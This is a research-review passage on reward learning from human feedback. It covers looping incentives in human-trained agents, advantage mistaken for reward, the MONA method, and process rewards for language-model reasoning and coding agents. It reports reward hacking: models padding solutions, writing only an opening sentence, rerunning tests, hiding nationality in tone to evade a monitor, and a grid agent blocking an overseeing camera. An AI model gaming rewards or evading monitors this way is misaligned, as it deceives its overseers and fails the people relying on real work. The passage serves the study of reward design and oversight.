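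Marklund and Van Roy test the idea on a 5×5 grid with two simulated people. Both want a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, and both expect it to get one step closer with probability 0.9 each time step. The second person also wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on one side comes back on the other. This person therefore thinks the bottom left corner is two steps from the goal instead of eight.

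Each step takes 1/0.9 time steps on average, and each time step away from the goal earns 1 less reward than one spent there. The first person therefore values the bottom left corner at −8.9 and the second at −2.2, while both value the centre, four steps away, at −4.4. Shown two clips that don't touch the goal, one ending in the centre and the other in the bottom left corner, the first person picks the centre 99% of the time and the second only 10%. A learner that assumed partial return would infer that the two people want different things.

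With bootstrapped returns, the learner recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal has a reward of 1 and every other square 0. That is a lot of choices for a problem with 50 unknown numbers (a reward and a value for each square). An error of 0.1 is also larger than it sounds, since guessing 0 for every square would give an error of 0.2.

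Marklund and Van Roy deliberately made this test hard by leaving out pairs of clips that end in the same square. When two clips end in the same state, that state's value cancels and the choice depends only on rewards. Using only such pairs sped up learning, and it helped most when they multiplied the person's values by up to eight, which otherwise slowed learning a great deal. Large values are likely where a distant end matters a lot, so the method needs the most data in the tasks where conflation is most dangerous. Pairs with a common ending may also be hard to find in Montezuma's Revenge because the game has so many possible screens.

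The method is safe to use on people who judge by partial return, because the learner can set V to zero everywhere. For the same reason, it wouldn't have helped with the frozen reward models if a program made the choices and the fault was bad timing. The method can also go wrong if people hold false beliefs about the task and judge how good each action was instead of where the clip ends.

So far the evidence comes from simulated people who choose exactly as the model assumes, in a world of only 25 squares. The second axiom also rules out a kind of belief that matters in practice. A rater may think that one clip ends in a permanent loss and the other in a world that can still turn out well. That rater expects a different long-run future after each clip, so the theorem doesn't cover their choices.

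## Human trainers and ninety grid worlds: task endings, loops and planning horizon

A person watching an agent can judge the place it has reached or the move it has just made. Chess players do both when they call a position winning and a move a blunder. The difference matters for a reward function because an agent can often stay in a good place and keep collecting reward, while a good move usually takes it somewhere else.

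### Dogs on a garden path

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and keep out of the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid of tiles. The path ran from the bottom left corner up the left side, then along the top to the house, and the other four tiles were garden. Each participant saw 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

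Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback along a loop that goes up the path, right, down through the garden and back to the start. Four of its six steps are correct (leaving the garden counts as one) and two are wrong. The loop earned +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. A dog trying to get as many treats as possible would therefore keep circling instead of going into the house, where the treats stop. The participants' beliefs about dogs don't explain why they rewarded the loop, since about nine in ten said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing.

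Their feedback fell into two main patterns, with 17 people in each. One group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. The other rewarded any step along the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn treats by pacing up and down. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a dog that maximizes reward.

The first group's mistake is easier to repair. If a teacher gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one, the direct walk scores 4 and each lap of the loop adds 2. Subtracting 1 from every reward keeps the teacher's relative ratings of the steps, but the direct walk now scores 0 and each lap loses 4, so the dog can do no better than walk to the house. The same subtraction doesn't fix the second group's feedback, because every step on the path then scores 0 in either direction and the dog has no reason to prefer the house to pacing.

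People might correct their rewards once they see a dog exploit them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments with learners that responded to the feedback. There were three versions with 180 people each, and every participant taught one of six learning programs. Four programs maximized reward, and two treated feedback as a sign of which action the teacher wanted. People could teach all six to stay on the path, but they often failed to get the reward maximizers into the house. They didn't cut the rewards that these learners were exploiting. In the first version, learners that planned ahead even got slightly more reward for the intermediate steps than learners that relied on habit. The task was teachable, since simulated teachers that mainly rewarded entering the house succeeded with all six programs.

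Longer training reduces the problem a little. When 37 people trained one dog that improved on a fixed schedule regardless of what they did, the loop still earned +0.67 on the last day. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, which then earned a total of about +0.19. That total was indistinguishable from zero, though correct steps still earned some reward.

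These experiments are strong evidence about how means get into a reward function. People praised good steps, which is a sensible way to tell a learner what to do, but the reward maximizers treated the praise as the goal. This didn't require anyone to misunderstand the task or look far ahead.

### When finishing costs the agent its praise

If most feedback is positive, an agent that reaches the goal misses out on further reward, because the feedback stops. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game had given more positive reward than negative.

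Knox and Stone fitted a reward function to the feedback of each of the 19 car trainers and trained new agents on these functions with various discount factors. The worst possible result was a car that never left the valley in the 400 steps allowed, and this happened with all 19 functions at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Under every function, agents collected more reward per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though the cars did far better at γ = 0. One weakness of this test is that the trainers had given their feedback to agents that maximized only the next reward, and they might have trained agents that planned further ahead differently.

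A second experiment removed that weakness. Each participant trained an agent live in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Knox and Stone assigned each agent's γ at random from 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, and had usable data from 42 people. Success fell as γ rose. At each γ, the agents that never reached the goal were the ones whose trainers had given the most praise relative to punishment. Trainers did adapt, and most punished more than they praised when γ was 0.99 or 1, but 35 of the 42 fitted reward functions still had at least one loop with a positive total.

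Knox and Stone then changed only what happened at the goal. The agent returned to the start and its run continued, so finishing gave access to more praise instead of cutting it off. The differences between γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 largely disappeared, and 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a run that never ends. If a run can end, adding a positive number favors continuing, and adding a negative number favors stopping.

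This remedy assumes an agent that plans well. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone compared their usual planner, which updated its value estimates for the whole maze, with one that mostly updated squares near the agent. Both had γ = 0.99 and a run that never ended. The median time to first reach the goal was 70 steps with the full planner and 250 with the local one. All estimates started at zero, so praise made familiar squares look better than untried ones, and the agent kept returning to them.

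### Advantage mistaken for reward

The same question arises when people choose between clips. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent acted better. In their example, each step has a reward of −1 and each clip shows two steps. The agent heads for the goal in the first clip and wastes its time in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but most people would presumably pick the first.

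The measure that separates the two clips is the advantage of each action,

$$A_*(s,a)=Q_*(s,a)-V_*(s)$$

where Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse one a negative advantage. In the example, the good clip scores 0. The bad one scores −4, because each of its steps loses 2.

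Knox and colleagues model the rater as picking the first of two clips with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}}A_*(s,a)-\sum_{\text{clip 2}}A_*(s,a)\Big)$$

The standard learner assumes this same formula, but with r̂ in place of A\*. Given enough choices, it can therefore fit them perfectly by setting r̂ = A\*. The designer then trains an agent on r̂, believing it is a reward function.

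With an exact advantage function, this does no harm. No action ever pays more than 0, so no run can total more than 0. In every state some action pays exactly 0, so an agent that always takes such an action gets a total of 0, which is the maximum. Taking any other action costs something that the agent can never win back. The best policies under r̂ are thus the best policies under the true reward, and the discount factor makes no difference, since discounting a row of zeros leaves zeros. (It is also the reward that potential-based shaping gives when the potential is V\*.)

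With a learned function, the data can't determine whether the best action should score 0, 0.5 or −0.5. Both clips in a pair have the same length, so adding 0.5 to every score adds the same amount to both totals and changes none of the predicted choices. The shift doesn't affect an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state, but it may greatly affect one that adds up the scores over a run, as it did with the dogs, because a long run collects the extra amount more often than a short one.

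### Ninety small worlds

Knox and colleagues base a prediction on the loop with the highest total score under the learned reward function. If that total is positive, an agent that maximizes the sum of scores will never finish, because it can repeat the loop forever. If the total is negative, the agent will end its run somewhere, because continuing forever would lower its sum without limit. If the total is positive and the task requires finishing, or the total is negative and the task requires continuing, this agent should do worse than one that just takes the highest-scoring action. In the other two cases, it should do as well or better.

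The study tested the prediction on 90 grid worlds. The best policy eventually ended the task in 60 of them and continued forever in the other 30. For each world, the study simulated raters who judged by advantage, using every combination of 10, 100 or 1,000 choices, clips of one or two steps, and choices with or without random error. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 of the 1,080 runs, and 73 of those differences were in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

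The 73 out of 75 is less impressive than it looks, because the rule follows almost by logic when future rewards aren't discounted, and Knox and colleagues arrived at it while analysing 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones. The rarity of the differences is more informative, since it suggests that mistaking advantage for reward often doesn't hurt performance. But the worlds had at most ten squares, the simulated raters behaved exactly as the model assumes, and two agents that perform equally may both perform badly. Knox and colleagues also don't know what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer can't tell beforehand whether an agent will favour finishing the task or avoid it. They warn that learned functions frequently give an agent an arbitrary bias in one of these directions.

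Showing raters what happens after the task ends reduces this bias. Suppose a rater compares two three-step clips. In one, the agent finishes on its first step and then sits in the finished state for two more. In the other, it takes three good steps without finishing. A rater who judges the quality of actions is indifferent, and the learner can match that judgment only by giving good steps the same score as sitting in the finished state. The designer sets that score to 0 because nothing more happens there, so good steps have to score about 0 too. If all clips stop at the finish, no comparison links the score of good steps to that of the finished state.

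In 30 larger grid worlds, adding such clips moved the score of the best action in each state closer to 0. More data moved it closer still, but it never reached 0. Agents that used the learned function as a reward performed poorly without these clips. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is partly why researchers commonly give every training run the same fixed length, since an extra 0.5 per step can't influence an agent that has no control over when its run ends.

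Mistaking an advantage function for a reward function can even help agents learn, as good reward shaping does. In 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 choices than from the true reward.

### Why one model ends in disaster and the other mostly doesn't

Marklund and colleagues show that a reward learned from forward-looking choices can produce the worst possible policy, while Knox and colleagues find that a similar mistake is mostly mild. Each finding holds for the raters it considers. The table compares the two cases in the three-state model, with M = 20 and an average wait of 15 steps. It gives the average per step for an agent trained on the value of each state and for one trained on the advantage of each action.

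| Policy | True reward | Value as reward | Advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trips to the end | 1.12 | 2.10 | 0 |
| Staying at the means | −1 | 16.76 | −2.12 |
| Staying in the common state | 0 | 0 | −1.12 |

The advantage is −2.12 for each step the agent stays at the means, which combines the tedium of the meeting (1) with the average reward the agent could have gained by moving on (1.12). A learning error would have to raise the score for staying by more than 2.12, relative to the other scores, to make the agent remain there.

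Which of the two columns applies depends on how raters treat luck and position. For example, two clips might start in the common state, with the agent choosing *move* in both but reaching the means only in the first. A rater who judges by where the clip ends strongly prefers the first clip. A rater who judges the action calls it a tie, since the salesperson searched equally hard both times and was lucky once. Only the first rater's choices teach the learner to reward being at the means.

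There is little evidence on which rater is more realistic. Knox and colleagues report from their own earlier work that advantage explains real people's choices better than partial return does. But bootstrapped return, which Marklund and colleagues rely on, also beats partial return in the example with the wasted steps, so this comparison can't distinguish advantage from bootstrapped return. The dog trainers split almost evenly between rewarding correct steps and rewarding being on the path. Even if raters judge only actions, a reward function that takes only the state as input can't express an advantage, because it must give *move* and *stay* the same score.

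### An agent that looks one step ahead

These failures all require an agent that adds up rewards over time. With γ = 0, an agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It therefore picks the best action if the reward equals either the action's value, Q\*, or its advantage, which differs from Q\* by the same amount for every action in a state. Loops don't matter because the agent ignores later rewards. Knox and Stone found that nearly all earlier systems trained by human reward used low discount factors, some of them 0, and that nobody had pointed out the pattern. One apparent exception had γ = 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its size.

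Even pure value is safe at γ = 0. Suppose each action in the three-state model rewards the agent with the value of the state it reaches. At the means, moving on to the end gives a reward of 18.88 and staying gives 16.76, so the agent moves on. In the common state, moving gives 16.76/15 = 1.12 on average and staying gives 0, so it moves. It therefore makes round trips, as the designer wants. But above a γ of about 0.11, the agent stays at the means forever. At γ = 0.12, for example, staying there forever is worth 16.76/(1 − γ) = 19.05, which is more than the 18.88 for the end plus the small discounted reward that follows.

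Chatbot training has relied on the same safeguard, perhaps unintentionally. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 fitted a reward function to choices between replies, then trained the model to maximize the reward of each reply as if the conversation ended there. That amounts to setting γ to 0 in a task that continues for many turns. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained if the function is a reward, since a good reply now might lead to a worse conversation later. If the raters were instead judging how good each reply was for the conversation as a whole, the function is an advantage, and picking the best-scoring reply is correct as long as the raters' forecasts are right. A developer who later trained a model to maximize the sum of these scores over whole conversations would bring back the problem with endings, because longer conversations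 would get a higher total if a typical reply scored above zero.

### Far-sighted approval for a short-sighted agent

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, turns this arrangement into a safety method. An overseer rates each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and training optimizes each action for its own rating alone. The designer rewards means on purpose, because an agent that looks only one step ahead wouldn't otherwise pursue them. The method is meant to stop the agent from learning plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later, even plans the overseer would never notice.

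Two of the three tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on tasks with two steps. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It collected more reward than the agent trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both agents received the same ratings, and the only difference was whether success in the second step could reinforce choices in the first. (Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it had something to learn, and they think this affected what it explored.)

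In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It made a Welsh applicant's finances sound healthy and an English applicant's identical finances sound worrying. A monitor that penalized any mention of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. The monitor's penalty contributed little to either result. In one experiment Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, and the pattern stayed the same.

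The third test was a grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when a box drops in. An agent that looks far enough ahead first blocks the camera with a box, so that the run continues, and then gets the reward for pushing both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues varied the planning horizon and the quality of the approval separately. Longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. With noisier approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task and needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

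The overseer's rating has to be a forecast. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced this forecast with the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved from each summary. Nationality then influenced the summaries again, because a summary with the right tone led the copy to the right answer. An overseer who rates by outcomes in this way rewards whatever produced them, including methods the overseer would have rejected.

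Relying on forecasts limits the agent to plans whose steps look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to learn it. Knox and Stone had earlier measured a similar limitation in a simpler setting. After training, they blocked the usual route through their maze just before the goal. Of the successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way. None with γ below 0.9 did, because they had learned the steps without learning where they were supposed to lead.

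MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The designer can make steps smaller so that the overseer can check them, but this shortens the agent's horizon further and leaves more planning to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where they thought it was enough to watch for cheating and correct the reward. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

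## Step-by-step rewards for language models

In MONA, an overseer rates each step, and training optimizes the step for that rating alone. Developers who train language models to solve mathematics problems also reward individual steps, but the standard method adds up the rewards over the whole solution. The model writes its solution in short steps, so the state is the problem plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward depends on the quality of each step, as scored by a second network, the process reward model.

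The meaning of the scores depends on how developers label the training data. For the PRM800K dataset, people marked whether each step was correct. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step, and counts the step as good if any attempt reaches the right answer. A score learned from these labels is a value, because it estimates whether the model can still solve the problem from that point. A developer who uses it as the reward at every step conflates value with reward, with a β of about 1.

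### Why a sum pays for padding

Suppose that a process reward model scores every step between 0 and 1, and that a problem takes four steps to solve.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Right answer, second step repeated ten more times | ten more at 0.9 | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| Right answer, ten empty steps added | ten more at 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
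| Mistake in the third step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Mistake in the third step, second step repeated ten more times | ten more at 0.9 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| One opening sentence, no solution | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Any extra step with a positive score raises the sum, so repeating a good step adds a lot and even an empty step adds a little. A bonus of 5 for the right answer isn't enough to fix this, because the honest solution then scores 8.5 while the wrong one with ten repetitions still scores 11. An extra step can never raise the minimum, though. Repeating a good step leaves it unchanged, and an empty step lowers it to 0.2. But because every further step is another chance of a low score, the minimum can rank one safe sentence above a full solution, as the last row shows.

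Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed the padding in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward of 5 for the right answer plus the process score of every step, and its solutions grew steadily longer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote five sensible-looking steps, such as "Establish formula", which all scored above 0.9. It then kept adding steps that were just an emoji or a single word. These scored 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the whole solution scored about 146. After one pass through the training data, the share of problems the model solved in MATH, a collection of competition problems, fell from 24.9% to 11.2%. Rewarding only right answers raised it to 30.6%.

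A fixed charge per step didn't reliably remove the incentive. If each step costs 0.5, repeating one that scores 0.9 still earns 0.4.

Gao and colleagues instead gave each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score, and dropped the last step's score. The intermediate scores then cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, so the total is the first step's score, however long the solution is. In the four-step example, the rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9 from the second step onward and 0.8 from the third, so each step before the last gets credit for its own score but not for later ones. This is close to MONA, except that the reward for a right answer still counts toward every step.

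By this arithmetic, the model still has a small incentive to add steps, because finishing earns nothing from the process reward while one more good-looking step earns up to 1. A second fix by the same group removes this incentive by subtracting a threshold from every score and capping the result at zero. Good steps then get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward, so padding can't raise the total. With both fixes, the model solved 31.4% of the problems, less than one percentage point more than when it was rewarded only for right answers. The fixes repaired the damage, but in this test the process reward added little. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists both fixes as remedies for repetition.

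### Taking the minimum

Process reward models already worked well for choosing the best of many finished solutions, where developers usually judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to training with a method called PURE, which gives almost all the weight to the worst step. That step and the ones before it share the blame, while later steps get neither credit nor blame.

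Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. When they summed the process rewards, training collapsed at step 25, even when correct answers also earned a reward. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. One solution from these runs began with three steps of planning, followed by six steps of work that contained mistakes. The process reward model gave the planning high scores and the mistakes negative ones, so training on the sum made planning more likely and solving less likely. The model learned to plan without solving the problem, because planning earned rewards even when it didn't lead to a solution, while attempting a solution risked a penalty.

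Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the average percent accuracy on the five tests. The models in the last column received process rewards on all problems but a reward for right answers on only about a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Process rewards | Right answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
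| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The models with process rewards also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. But the headline figure of 53.3 depends on AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, where the combined version scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60. On the remaining four tests, all three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average between 45.3 and 46.0. The 49.3 for process rewards alone also seems to be an error, since the five scores behind it average 48.3, the same as for the version rewarded only for right answers. On the other two models, combining the two rewards still has an advantage without AMC23.

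Using the minimum didn't make process rewards safe on their own. From training step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scored these openings highly because it reads from left to right and can't detect that no solution follows. The accuracies in the table exclude this decline because they come from the best saved version of each model. Adding a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

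### A perfect score for an opening sentence

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured how far process reward and accuracy can diverge. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, with process reward as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from a Skywork model that estimates the chance of success. In the other, it was the lowest of the step scores from a Qwen model that looks for the first error.

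| Process reward model | Process reward after training | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, last step | above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Qwen, minimum | 1.0 | 0% |

In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps. The trained model wrote one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stopped.

The Skywork run produced elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems, rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The model before training had averaged 0.246. They conclude that 43% of the gain was stylistic. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since hardly any of the answers were right.

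The experiment shows that a model can earn a nearly perfect process reward without solving any problems, even when the step rewards aren't summed. It can't show how often a stronger model would cheat, because this model was too small to solve many AIME problems and so had almost no honest way to earn a high reward.

### Overpaid steps and misjudged steps

Papers on process rewards often call all these failures reward hacking, but they have two different causes. Sometimes a step is valid, but the reward treats it as if it were the end (an over-rewarded step). In other cases a step is worthless, but the process reward model scores it as valid (a misjudged step). If the behavior would still be rewarded even when the model correctly judged whether each step is correct and relevant, the problem is over-rewarding rather than misjudgment.

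| Behavior | Would it still pay? | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a correct step | yes | overpaid | pay differences or the minimum |
| Planning without solving | yes | overpaid | pay the minimum |
| Writing only an opening sentence | yes | overpaid | reward the right answer |
| Adding emoji as steps | no | misjudged | better step scores |
| Polished but flawed reasoning | no | misjudged | better step scores |
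| Answering "Thank you" | no | misjudged | better step scores, or reward the right answer |

More accurate scores won't help with steps that are rewarded too much. A step announcing that the model will now solve the problem contains no error, so an accurate judge of errors gives it full marks. A better way of combining scores also does little about a confident wrong argument if every step in it scores highly. Many real cases involve both inaccurate scores and a poor way of combining them. The emoji steps that Gao and colleagues found were misjudged, but at 0.2 each they did serious damage only because the model could add any number of them.

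Repetition is a borderline case. A repeated correct step is still correct, but it no longer helps. A process reward model that scored each step by how much it improves the chance of success would give the repeat no reward. That would change what is rewarded, from correct steps to net progress.

### Agents that rerun their tests

The same questions arise when language models work as agents, running commands and editing files over many turns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes agents that meet a procedural requirement without using the result, such as by calling a search tool and then guessing the answer.

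*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to fix bugs in real software. Each agent wrote a plan with several stages and then carried it out. A successful run earned 1 and a failed run −1. The steps in each stage earned a little more or less depending on whether the stage had met its conditions, some of which a language model judged. A condition could require repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, but an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times in a row.

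Testing after a change helps fix a bug, but testing again with nothing changed is worthless, so this is mainly a case of misjudging a step's value. The remedy was a list of suspicious patterns that a program can detect, such as repeated or empty commands. A step that matches a pattern loses reward. The check never adds reward, so an agent can't exploit it by collecting bonuses.

To test the penalty's effect, Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it. The model solved 44.0% of the test problems before training, 56.0% after training with the penalty and 49.4% after training without it. Without the penalty, repeated commands rose by 66.8% over the untrained model. The agent still improved despite this padding, but by less than half as much as it did with the penalty.

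The agents learned to pad even though success always earned more than failure in these runs. With the stage rewards but without the penalty, each step earned at least 0.5 in a successful run and at most −0.8 in a failed one. The training method may explain the padding. An agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training reinforces steps that earned more than comparable steps in the other attempts. When every attempt fails, they all receive the same −1, so the agent can learn only from differences in the stage rewards, even if those rewards are misleading.

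### Paying for partial progress on purpose

The main reason to reward progress on long tasks is that an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail if only success is rewarded. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of eight (0.95⁸). Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, therefore built 1,170 practice tasks that measure progress exactly. In one, the agent has to turn six months of messy sales records into a clean database. A program generates the correct data first and then corrupts it, so it can compare the agent's files with the correct ones after every turn.

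The progress score Φ runs from 0 to 1. Each part of the work counts only as far as the parts it depends on are right, so a correct total computed from a wrong table earns nothing. Φ falls if the agent destroys finished work. The reward for a run is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.25\,\Phi & \text{if the agent submits a correct result}\\ 0.25\,\Phi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where Φ is the score at the end. Because only the final score counts, going back and forth earns nothing. Hu and colleagues deliberately don't set the final potential to zero, as the theorem on potential-based shaping would require, because all failed runs would then earn the same again. A success earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25.

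The table gives the share of attempts in which an agent solved the task completely. The 27-billion-parameter agent started from Qwen3.8-27B and the 320-billion-parameter one from GLM-5.3-Flash. The first three tests use only computing and mathematics tasks.

| Test | Agent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, 18 tasks | 27B | 12% | 16% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 tasks | 27B | 9% | 14% |
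| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 tasks | 27B | 4% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 27B | 76% | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 tasks | 320B | 20% | 27% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 tasks | 320B | 29% | 37% |

Complete solutions became more common everywhere, so these agents did not settle for partial progress. This doesn't show that the ordering of rewards prevented it. The ordering would have been enough to prevent it if an agent could choose its result with certainty, but an agent chooses between policies that succeed some of the time, and it compares their average rewards. Suppose an agent has finished nine tenths of a database and can attempt one last repair, which works 15% of the time.

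| Policy | Success rate | Φ after a failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at nine tenths | 0% | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Attempt the repair, failure ruins the database | 15% | 0 | 0.188 |
| Attempt the repair, failure ruins most of it | 15% | 0.3 | 0.251 |

If a failed repair ruins everything, the agent earns more reward by stopping, although stopping never succeeds. Hu and colleagues prove that, with a weight of 0.25, the reward can favor the less successful policy only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This limit is reassuring for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, but they put the success rate of untrained open models on such tasks at about 10% or lower. Because that is below 20%, a policy that never succeeds can earn more reward than the best one available. Lowering the weight to 0.05 would shrink the limit to just under 5 points.

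The ordering is therefore not enough by itself. The kind of task probably protects these agents. An agent loses nothing by submitting and can copy its files before a risky repair, so it rarely has to choose between keeping its progress and trying to finish. An agent that negotiates a contract or operates a machine may not be able to save its progress this way.

The detailed results don't show whether some of this happened anyway. On Agents' Last Exam, the 27B agent's additional complete solutions were all in mathematics and science. In machine learning, its average partial score rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but it still solved no task completely. In coding, its average partial score rose from 0.74 to 0.82, while the share of tasks it solved completely stayed at 20%. An agent that had learned to collect partial credit would produce this pattern, but so would one that had improved and still found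 the last part of each task too hard. The second explanation is plausible for coding, where even the strongest commercial models in the comparison completed only 20% of tasks.

Hu and colleagues also compared ways of rewarding progress on a 9B model. With a reward for success alone, the model solved one of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, the same as before training. With their reward, it solved two. When the reward at every turn was the current value of Φ, it again solved one, and more runs ended because the agent ran out of space before submitting anything. A difference of one task is weak evidence, but longer runs are to be expected when every turn in a nearly finished workspace earns a reward.

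### What outcome rewards leave unchecked

A developer could avoid overrewarding steps by rewarding only the result, but the model would then get no learning signal from problems where all its attempts fail. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that two small Qwen models failed every sampled attempt on 42% and 46% of the problems in MATH, and on about 80% of a harder set. Rewarding only the result also gives the same credit to every part of a correct solution, including steps that contributed nothing.

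Their method uses process rewards only for problems on which every attempt fails. If any attempt succeeds, the reward depends only on whether each answer is right. They report that average accuracy on six tests rose by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger, with less reward hacking than when process scores replaced the answer check. The restriction limits the damage from a bad process score because the score can never outweigh a right answer.

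Within the failed groups, though, VeriGate still credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then subtracts the group's average and rescales. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cancels any bonus that raises all credits in the group equally. It does not cancel the gain from padding a single attempt. If every step scores 0.5 in two failed attempts, one with five steps and the other with ten, the average credit per step is 1.5 in the short attempt and 2.75 in the long one. Training therefore favors the long attempt, although none of its steps is better.

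Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning that leads to a good result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied language models that compare two answers, write a critique and pick the one they judge better. Typically, 20 to 30% of the correct picks came with a flawed critique, such as one that praised the better answer for a trivial reason and missed a factual error in the other. For one small model, the figure was 44%. With only two options, a model can often pick correctly by luck, and rewarding the pick then reinforces the flawed critique too.

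In mathematics, the same group found that right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number. The case for using process rewards to check reasoning is therefore weak where right answers are hard to reach by accident, and strong where a guess or a shortcut can produce them. Even in mathematics, however, training can go wrong. In one run by Cheng and colleagues that combined answer rewards with doubled process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check rewarded these solutions, the process reward model did not penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates.

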